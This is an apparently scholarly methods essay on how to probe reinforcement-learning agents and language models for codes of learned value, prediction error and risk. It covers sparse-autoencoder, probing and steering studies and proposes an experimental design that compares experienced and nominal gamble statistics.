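
GPT-4o mini behaved differently in the conversation format. In task 2, 92% of its choices matched the rule of switching unless the last choice had brought a gain. Option A never brings a gain and B usually loses 1, so an agent using this rule mostly alternates between them. That the model chose B 49% of the time is therefore weak evidence of how it values B.

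These agents had to answer with a single character, so the results may not apply to models that can reason before answering. They also may not apply to newer models. GPT-4o mini has trouble even when it doesn't need to learn from outcomes. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), it chose a gamble over a sure option with a higher expected value in 54% of trials, while GPT-5.2 did so in 3%.

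### Learned values and prediction errors in Llama 3 70B

Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that rare outcomes do not surprise language models because the models have no expectations about outcomes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found evidence against this when they looked for learned values and prediction errors inside another 2024 model, Llama 3 70B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than single units.

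In the main task, Llama went left or right to reach one of two states, then went left or right again for a reward. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random moves in the first seven rounds. The regressors came from a Q-learner, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state. Demircan and colleagues computed its prediction errors as

reward + 0.99 × (highest action value in the next state) − (current action value).

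This quantity is called a temporal-difference error. The Q-learner changed its values by 0.1 times the error, averaged over the last four moves. A second set of regressors ignored future rewards. Both sets model the agent's estimate using the rewards it received.

The best-matching feature, in block 34 of the network's 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. The researchers chose to average over four moves partly because doing so fitted the activations well, so this figure may be slightly too high. Prediction errors also shrink as a learner improves, so any feature that fades over a prompt would correlate with them. To test the match further, the researchers changed the rewards or the transitions between states partway through some runs, and the feature jumped when the prediction error did.

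Setting this feature to zero before each choice made Llama earn less and choose less like the Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make its choices less like the Q-learner's. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents on a grid. Removing four features that correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' prediction errors made its predictions clearly worse. Together, these interventions are good evidence that Llama uses something like a prediction error.

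The study could not test whether Llama encodes risk, because the rewards in the main task were fixed. Once Llama had tried a final move, the experienced and nominal means of that move's reward were equal and the variance was zero.

A third task, without rewards, did compare two regressors based on experience. Llama read a random walk through 15 linked words and predicted the next word. The regressors were the observed frequency of each transition between words and the successor representation, which estimates how often each word will appear in the future, with later visits counting less. The best features had an average correlation of 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with the transition frequencies, so the successor representation described what Llama had learned better than simple counting did.

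### Counts, positions and frequencies

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) probed two other models from 2024 as the models read sequences of 100 random binary symbols. Their probes used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The table gives R² on held-out data for the best layer. The pseudo-count estimate adds imaginary prior observations to the real ones, as Laplace's rule does.

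| Target | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones and position in the sequence | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Observed frequency of ones | 0.904 | 0.779 |
| Pseudo-count estimate | 0.926 | 0.801 |

Chlon and colleagues consider the lower scores for frequency consistent with networks that carry the count and position forward and combine them later. However, the scores may only reflect the type of probe, because frequency is the count divided by the position and a linear probe cannot divide.

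Suppose the activations contained only the exact count and position. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a linear probe covered all 100 positions, its R² would be about 0.72 for the observed frequency and 0.79 for Laplace's pseudo-count estimate. A lower score for frequency is therefore no evidence that the network lacks it. The higher score for the pseudo-count estimate is only weak evidence that the network represents a Bayesian estimate, because a linear probe can predict that estimate more easily from counts.

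The models' predictions are better evidence on this point. After four symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over different orders of the same symbols, were closer to a Bayesian estimate than to the observed frequency. After four zeros, for example, the observed frequency of ones is 0, but the Bayesian estimate used in the study is 0.1. After 256 symbols the two estimates were almost equal, so the comparison could no longer show which one the model was following.

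The order of the examples also affected the predictions, although the counts are a sufficient statistic for this task. When Chlon and colleagues changed the network's position numbers so that they no longer indicated where each example came in the list, the variation due to order fell by a factor of about 21, and the predictions became slightly less accurate.

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information, the researchers copied activations between prompts with different counts, a method called activation patching. They scored how far this moved the prediction towards the source prompt's, where 0 means no change and 1 a complete match. Copying only four directions in the activations, identified from separate prompts, scored 0.88 at layer 24 and 0.85 at layer 26. Random directions of the same size scored about −0.05.

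This is strong evidence that the four directions affect the prediction, but it doesn't show which statistic they represent. The method selects whatever differs between the two prompts, which could be the count, the frequency or a nearly finished prediction of the next symbol. The last possibility is plausible because Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers.

### Steering choices between described gambles

Researchers can also change a model's willingness to take risks by steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma 2 9B, another 2024 model. Their gambles paid $0, $50 or $100, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. The model made 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, and each gamble it chose was then paired with a new random one. Gambles received high preference scores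 if they were similar to ones the model chose frequently.

The researchers then fitted a regression to predict these scores from the model's activations, and used its weights as the steering vector. Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often in four test problems, while subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector based on words about risk and safety had little effect.

Nominal probabilities are the right regressor here because the prompt states them. But the preference scores combine value with risk. Even a risk-neutral chooser prefers a gamble with a higher chance of $100, so the vector may partly encode how attractive a gamble is. A better test of a risk code would use nominal mean and variance as separate regressors. For example, a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or $0 have the same mean, 50, but variances of 0 and 2,500.

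Successful steering also does not by itself show that a model represents variance, because other changes affect risk taking too. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used steering to gradually change how large a lottery's payoff had to be before agents chose it, which prompting could not do. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), one method of inducing fear made Qwen3-8B almost never gamble.

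### Stored outcomes and remembered gambles

When a language model chooses between gambles based on a history of outcomes, all the past payouts are still in its context. Attention can copy them into the activations that a researcher probes. If the activations contain 20 separate payouts, a linear probe can give each a weight of 1/20 and output the exact experienced mean, even if the network never calculated an average.

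The same problem affects variance. In the running example, the experienced mean and variance are almost perfectly correlated, so a probe that adds up stored payouts will also predict the variance. Testing the probe on histories of a different length can help detect this, because weights of 1/20 give the wrong average for 100 payouts.

In Horowitz and Plonsky's full-record format, agents' choices mostly followed the last outcome. A probe might decode an accurate average from the stored outcomes of such an agent even though the average has little influence on its choices.

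A model might also recognise a gamble from its training data. Nominal statistics can then improve the fit even if the regression accounts for the whole history in the prompt, because the model learned the odds during training.

Ge and colleagues chose gambles that resemble well-known ones without copying them, to make recall less likely. But their first pair is a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with both payoffs divided by 25. One problem that Zhu and colleagues tested, an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, uses the same numbers as another problem from that paper.

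A model is even more likely to recall training text when the options are real investments. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) steers a model's choice between US Treasuries and an S&P 500 index fund. A model can learn about the returns and risks of both from its training text, so neither programmed odds nor a record of outcomes in the prompt would fully describe the information it has about them.

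## Building a probe from each agent's own record

A researcher who keeps a full record of an agent's outcomes can compute every candidate regressor and compare how well each fits the activations. The procedure below follows from the theory and evidence in earlier sections, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole on a reinforcement-learning agent.

Suppose 40 agents each draw 20 times from each of 12 gambles and learn by changing their weights. Each gamble has its own cue, such as a colour, and every agent gets separate random outcomes. The table lists four of the gambles, and the other eight are the same four with 1 or 2 added to every payoff.

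| Common payoff (probability 0.9) | Rare payoff (0.1) | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| 2 | −8 | 1 | 9 | −2.67 |
| 1.5 | −3.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −2.67 |

The nominal mean, variance and skewness are uncorrelated across the set of gambles. The researcher decides which gamble comes next, so an early loss can't make an agent draw a gamble less often. Wilson and Niv describe the same method in one of the experiments they reanalysed. On some trials people saw only one option and had to take it, so they kept experiencing options they would otherwise have avoided. The researcher should also assign the cues at random for each agent, so that a cue's colour carries no information about the odds.

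### Logging what the agent learned from

An outcome belongs in the record if it was used in a learning update, or entered the network's current input or memory, before the researcher read the activations. An outcome that is in a replay buffer but has not yet been sampled has not affected the weights. If the researcher reads the activations when the cue for the 12th draw appears, the record for that gamble stops at the 11th payout.

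The log needs the agent, gamble, cue, payout and time of each draw. If the agent uses a replay buffer, the log also needs the outcomes used in each update and the weight each one received. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) corrects the bias from replaying some outcomes more often by multiplying each update by

(1/(*N* × *P*))^β,

where *N* is the number of outcomes in the buffer and *P* is the chance of picking that outcome. The correction is complete when β is 1, but the method starts with a lower β and raises it to 1 over the course of training.

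In the earlier example of a buffer with 2 wins worth 10 and 18 blanks, the agent replayed each win three times as often as each blank. With β at 1, wins have 10% of the total weight, which matches their share of the buffer. With β at 0.5, they have 16%, so the estimate moves towards 1.6 instead of 1. The chance of replaying an outcome usually depends on the agent's latest prediction error for it, as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) notes, so the researcher cannot work out these weights from the payouts alone.

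For a network that learns in context, the record is everything in its input, including any odds stated in the text. The researcher should also save the random seeds and some intermediate copies of the weights, which takes few resources and lets them rebuild a lost log.

### Turning the record into regressors

For every agent and gamble, the researcher computes these candidates:

- The number of draws and the number of times each payoff appeared.
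- The experienced mean, variance and skewness.
- Recency-weighted versions of these, from running averages of the payoff, its square and its cube. The learning rate is the agent's own if the researcher knows it. Otherwise the researcher tries several.
- The posterior mean under a chosen prior.

The first section's record of 20 draws, with wins on the 2nd, 5th and 8th, had an experienced mean of 1.5 and a recency-weighted mean of 0.64. With a uniform prior on the win probability, the posterior mean is 10 × 4/22, or 1.82.

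Recency is only one possible weighting. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how deep agents tend to overfit their first experiences, which damages later learning. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that newer work gives other explanations for such learning problems, such as units that stop activating. The researcher can check the weighting without settling this debate by splitting the 20 draws into four blocks of five and regressing the activation on all four block averages. If a unit codes a plain average, the four coefficients are equal. If it codes a recency-weighted mean with a learning rate of 0.1, they are in the proportions 0.08, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.41. If early outcomes count most, the coefficients fall from the first block to the last.

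No regression can separate some of the candidates unless the design changes. Every agent draws each gamble 20 times, so for any one gamble the posterior mean is a linear function of the experienced mean. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a network's beliefs about a hidden state were linearly equivalent to its predictions of the next symbol, so no linear probe could distinguish them. Reading the activations after 5 and 10 draws as well as 20 makes the two means distinguishable. For example, one win in five draws and four wins in 20 have the same observed frequency, 0.2, but give posterior means of 0.29 and 0.23 for the win probability.

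The prior can also cause a problem by making an agent's posterior mean equal the nominal mean. In this set the rarer payoff always has a 10% chance. An agent that had learned this from many similar sets would know a gamble's nominal mean once it had seen both payoffs and could tell which was rarer. Varying the odds from gamble to gamble would prevent this.

### Correlations after sampling

Outcome statistics can be correlated in an agent's experience even when the set of gambles is balanced. In this design, the experienced mean and variance have an expected correlation of 0.40 among the six right-skewed gambles and −0.40 among the six left-skewed ones. These correlations cancel across the whole set only on average, so the researcher should recompute every correlation from each agent's log.

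The two halves also provide a check on any apparent risk code. Combining the nominal mean with the experienced variance produces a false coefficient on variance, which is positive for right-skewed gambles and negative for left-skewed ones. If a unit really codes variance, its coefficient has the same sign in both halves.

### Histories without the rare outcome

Each history has a 12% chance of containing no rare payoff, so about 58 of the 480 histories will have none. Their experienced variance is 0, which accurately summarizes what the agent saw and should stay in the analysis. Their skewness is undefined. Entering 0 would treat the sample as symmetric, and entering the nominal value would reflect rare payoffs the agent never saw.

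Leaving out every agent with such a gap would remove most of the data, because only 21% of agents, about 8 of the 40, see the rare payoff in all 12 gambles. Leaving out only the individual histories that lack the rare payoff keeps more data, but the remaining histories overrepresent that payoff. In the running example, their experienced means average 1.14 instead of 1.

A reasonable compromise is to keep all 480 histories for models of mean and variance and add a regressor that marks whether the rare payoff appeared. Models that include skewness can use only the 422 or so histories in which it did, so the researcher should refit any rival model on those same histories before comparing scores.

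The researcher can also test whether a probe can detect if the agent has seen the rare payoff. Always guessing "yes" is right 88% of the time, so raw accuracy is misleading. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the probe's improvement over this constant guess by the largest improvement possible. A probe with 94% accuracy scores (0.94 − 0.88)/(1 − 0.88), or 0.5.

### Comparing the models on held-out agents

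Even with 1,000 recordings of each response, the data come from only 480 histories in 40 agents. Treating the recordings as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%.

The 480 histories are not fully independent either, because the 12 gambles in one agent share a network, and an outcome from one gamble can change the agent's response to another. This makes the agent the safest unit of analysis. The simplest method is to average the recordings for each history and then compute one score per agent. A multilevel model uses the data more fully by separately estimating the variation between agents and within them. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* discusses this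 approach for data such as repeated measurements from the same neuron. For questions about the single recordings themselves, such as how much they vary, Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) offer a method in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*.

Using many agents also guards against generalizing from one unusual network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of binary symbols contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. The study then replaced units' activations with those from another input to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer. That group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

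To compare the models, the researcher uses 32 agents to fit each one and choose any learning rate, then scores it on the other eight. Doing this five times, with a different eight held out each time, gives every agent a held-out R² for every model. The researcher then reports the average difference in R² between two models, with a confidence interval based on the 40 agents. The researcher also holds out some of the gambles so that a flexible model cannot score well by identifying them.

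One practical difficulty is that the same unit can serve different functions in different networks. Starting every agent from the same weights helps but doesn't guarantee that their units will match. Neuroscientists face this problem with people's brains. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes one of their solutions, hyperalignment, which maps each person's responses into a common space.

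However, if the researcher aligns agents by their responses to the same gamble, the method will favour the nominal statistics, because these are the same for every agent while experienced outcomes differ by chance. A fairer alignment would use a few extra gambles whose outcomes are identical for every agent. Agents that learn in context avoid the problem, because the researcher can feed many histories to each network, fit a separate probe for each network and hold out histories instead of agents.

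The table shows the average R² expected in this design from a unit with no other noise. Rows about means use means as regressors, and rows about variances use variances. The recency-weighted unit has a learning rate of 0.1.

| Unit codes | Nominal statistic | Agent's own experienced statistic | Another agent's experienced statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced mean | 0.70 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Recency-weighted mean | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
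| Nominal mean | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Experienced variance | 0.42 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Nominal variance | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If half of a unit's variation is unrelated noise, every entry in the table is half as large. The most useful comparison is between the last two columns, as in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's test with other sessions. Only a unit that codes experience fits its own agent's record better than other agents' records. With 40 agents, each one has 39 other records for comparison.

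The table also shows that an approximate model of experience can be good enough. The plain experienced mean explains 91% of the variation in a recency-weighted unit, compared with 64% for the nominal mean. Showing that the unit uses recency weighting is harder, because the two experienced regressors have a correlation of 0.95. Wilson and Niv recommend calculating such correlations before an experiment to find out whether the experiment could detect the difference.

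### The crossed test

Comparing models on held-out agents relies on chance differences between histories. In a stronger test, the researcher chooses the histories. The researcher takes two gambles that pay 10 or 0, one with a win probability of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, and gives both the same history of four wins in 20 draws. This history is plausible for both, with a probability of 0.09 for the first gamble and 0.22 for the second. The researcher then gives the first gamble several different histories.

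The table shows the value each hypothesis predicts. The evenly spaced wins come on the 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th draws. The recency-weighted mean uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, and the posterior mean uses a uniform prior.

| Win probability | History | Nominal mean | Experienced mean | Recency-weighted mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 wins in 20, evenly spaced | 1 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
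| 0.2 | The same history | 2 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
| 0.1 | 4 wins, then 16 blanks | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 win in 20, on the 10th draw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1 win in 5, on the 5th draw | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Only a unit that codes the nominal mean responds differently between the first two rows. Moving the wins to the start changes only the recency-weighted unit's response. The last row distinguishes a unit that codes the posterior mean from one that codes the experienced mean.

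The same histories can be used to test a code for risk. The nominal variances in the first two rows are 9 and 16, while the experienced variance is 16 in both. With one win in 20 draws, the experienced variance is 4.75 and the nominal variance is still 9. Mean and variance rise together in these histories, so a risk test also needs pairs of histories with equal means but different variances. For example, four payouts of 10 in 20 draws and eight payouts of 5 in 20 draws both have a mean of 2, but their variances are 16 and 6.

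If the researcher gives two identical inputs different labels, "0.1" and "0.2", the activations will be the same regardless of what the network encodes. The test is informative only if it preserves every route by which information about the odds could normally reach the agent, such as the usual cues, earlier training and text in the prompt. A difference between the first two rows then shows that this information reached the agent by one of these routes.

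The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence by itself. Comparing the size of the difference with the effect of experience is more informative. Going from one win to four raises the experienced mean by 1.5. If that changes the activation by 1.5 units, the activation changes by one unit for each unit of experienced mean. The nominal means differ by 1, so if the confidence interval for the effect of nominal odds is within 0.1 of zero, the nominal mean has at most a tenth of the experienced mean's effect per unit.

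The researcher could instead wait for matching histories to occur by chance, which avoids artificial sequences. Given four wins in 20 draws, every order of wins and losses is equally likely under either set of odds, so the comparison would be fair. But an agent has only a 2% chance of getting four wins from each gamble, so finding 40 matched agents would require running about 2,000, far more than if the researcher supplied the histories.

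### Replaying one agent's history to another

A researcher can also give two agents the same complete record and see whether they learn the same thing. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this tandem learning. An active agent plays and learns as usual, while a passive agent with different starting weights trains on the same batches of outcomes in the same order. The passive agent's choices have no effect on the data.

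Two networks trained on an identical record can still learn different value estimates. Across 57 Atari games, the two networks usually assigned similar values to the active agent's preferred actions but agreed less on other actions. After 100 million steps of training, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average, and the passive agent generally performed much worse.

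Ostrovski and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the passive network extrapolating badly to actions that the active agent rarely tried. The passive agents did relatively better when the active ones explored more. Chen, Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment (*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, 2025). They compared active and passive agents on 31 tasks. In one maze, the places along the active agent's route appeared in its training data a median of 650 times. The passive agent, trained on the same data in the same order, took a route through places that appeared a median of 37 times. Adding data from exploration reduced the passive agents' disadvantage.

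The 12-gamble design should largely avoid this problem because every agent draws every gamble 20 times. The researcher can train a second set of 40 agents, each on one original agent's record but from different starting weights. If a unit codes the experienced mean, its values in two agents with the same record should correlate at close to 1, compared with 0.70 for agents with different records. If it codes the nominal mean, both correlations should be close to 1. If the values still differ between agents with the same record, the starting weights or other randomness in training must have affected the estimate, and no summary of the record will fully predict it.

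Two agents with the same record have experienced the same chance outcomes, so each pair counts as one independent case in the final analysis. The second set therefore doubles the amount of training but leaves the sample size at 40.

Replaying a record to a network that learns in context only requires copying the record into its input. The network may treat a supplied record differently from one it collected, because its own choices would have produced a different sequence. Chen and colleagues tested decision-pretrained transformers with both supplied and self-collected records. Reordering the outcomes changed the networks' choices in both cases, so their sensitivity to order was not due only to being given data they hadn't collected.

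### Controls and interventions

A regressor can outperform the alternatives in every comparison even if the agent never learned what it describes. Untrained networks and recent inputs alone sometimes predict a statistic as well as trained activations do, so the researcher should run the same probes on the untrained networks and the inputs. *When Does Reward Teach State?* adds a control task with arbitrary labels. Here, the researcher would assign a random number to each of the 12 gambles. If the probe predicts those numbers on new recordings, it can identify the gambles and may be mapping each one to its statistic.

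An agent's behaviour can also make a probe look better or worse. If an agent mostly stays in a few situations, a probe trained on its ordinary behaviour has an easier task. *When Does Reward Teach State?* therefore also probes agents during random play. For gambles, the crossed test serves the same purpose by supplying the histories.

To find out whether the agent uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and observe the agent's choices. One method is to move the activations along the probe's variance direction and then have the agent choose between the gamble and a sure amount. If the agent uses the information, its choices should change more than they do when the activations are moved the same distance in a random direction.

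X's study of networks that track hidden states shows why such controls matter. It replaced a network's activations with the average activations for a chosen state and measured the remaining error in the output, where 0 is a perfect match to that state. When the symbols revealed the states clearly, the error fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the correct state's average and rose to 0.938 with a wrong state's. When the symbols revealed little, the correct average reduced the error from 0.0393 to 0.0223, which would look like a success without the control, but a wrong average reduced it almost as far, to 0.0228.

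Averages like these can also produce activations that the network never reaches. Swapping in activations from another real history avoids this. The two histories with a mean of 2 and variances of 16 and 6 would be a suitable pair. If the swap changes how often the agent accepts the gamble, something that differs between the two histories affects its choices. It could be the variance, but the largest payout also differs, so the researcher needs several pairs. If nothing changes, the network may still represent variance without acting on it.

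### Noisy, collinear or missing records

Experienced moments are computed from the same noisy outcomes the agent learned from. This noise is the most common objection to them, but it becomes an error in the regressor only if the agent has another source of information.

Collinearity is a more serious problem. With a correlation of 0.40 between experienced mean and variance, the confidence intervals for their coefficients are about 9% wider than with no correlation. When many agents each sample the same right-skewed gamble, the correlation is 0.99 and the intervals are seven times as wide. Including both left-skewed and right-skewed gambles reduces the correlation and has no drawback. Supplying histories in which mean and variance are uncorrelated is more effective, but some of those histories may be unlike anything the agent would normally encounter.

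Drawing more from each gamble makes the experienced moments more stable and leaves fewer histories without the rare payoff, but it also makes the experienced and nominal statistics more alike. With 200 draws per gamble, the nominal mean explains 96% of the variation in a unit that codes the experienced mean, up from 70%, and the nominal variance explains 88% of the variation in a unit that codes the experienced variance, up from 42%. More draws therefore help a researcher detect that a unit codes variance but make it harder to show which variance it codes, and collecting 200 draws takes ten times as long.

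Forced balanced sampling prevents both the hot stove effect and large differences in sample size, but the agent no longer chooses what to learn about. A researcher studying how risk codes develop under free sampling therefore can't use it, and has to include the number of draws as a regressor instead.

Another objection is that the agent may not compute experienced moments, particularly variance and skewness. The procedure allows for this by testing several candidates and accepting that none may fit. If a probe for experienced variance fails on held-out agents, in a design that could have detected a risk code, that is much better evidence against such a code than if a probe for nominal variance fails.

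If the record no longer exists but the researcher has the code and random seeds, the best remedy is to rerun the training and log it. The rerun takes as much compute as the original, and small differences in hardware or software can change the outcomes, so the researcher should check the rerun agent's weights against a saved copy of the original's. If only part of the log survives, the researcher can use that part along with the nominal mean, but should not treat the coefficient on the nominal mean as evidence that the agent encodes the nominal odds.

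A simulated record cannot replace a lost one. A new history drawn from the programmed odds is like another agent's record, so its mean explains only 49% of the variation in a unit that codes the experienced mean, less than the nominal mean explains. Simulation is useful for estimating how much luck could have changed a result and for testing significance. Shin, Jang and colleagues compared how well neurons' activity fit an animal's real record with how well it fit records from a simulated learner, and this kept false positives near 5% in artificial data.

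Another remedy is to correct for the measurement error. In this design, a probe trained on nominal means has a slope of 0.70 when the unit codes the experienced mean, and dividing by 0.70 restores it to 1. A nominal R² of 0.35 would imply an R² of about 0.50 with the true record. The correction widens the confidence interval. It also assumes that the unit codes the experienced mean, which is the main question, and the uncorrected figures were right if the unit codes the nominal mean instead.

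### When nominal statistics are the better choice

Nominal statistics are the natural choice when the agent reads the odds in a prompt or on a display. If it also sees outcomes and gives them weight, both kinds of statistic belong in the comparison.

Nominal statistics are also adequate when an agent draws very many times and learns slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001, the effective sample size is 1,999, and after 5,000 draws the starting value has less than 1% of the weight. For the 12 gambles, the nominal mean would then explain 99.6% of the variation in a unit that codes the agent's estimate of the mean, and the nominal variance would explain about 99% in a unit that codes its estimate of the variance, so a complete log would improve the fit very little. This holds only if the odds stay fixed and no payoff is extremely rare. A payoff with a one in a thousand chance would appear only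 about twice in an effective sample of 1,999.

If a researcher wants to know how well an agent tracks its environment, the nominal statistics are the correct target, because an agent with an unlucky sample is wrong about the odds. The agent's record still helps explain its errors. Suppose a linear probe predicts the nominal means of the 12 gambles with an R² of 0.49. If the agent remembered its draws perfectly and knew nothing else, a probe could reach 0.70. Of the 0.51 missing from a perfect R² of 1, 0.30 comes from the luck of the draws, and the other 0.21 comes from how the agent learned or from the limits of the probe.
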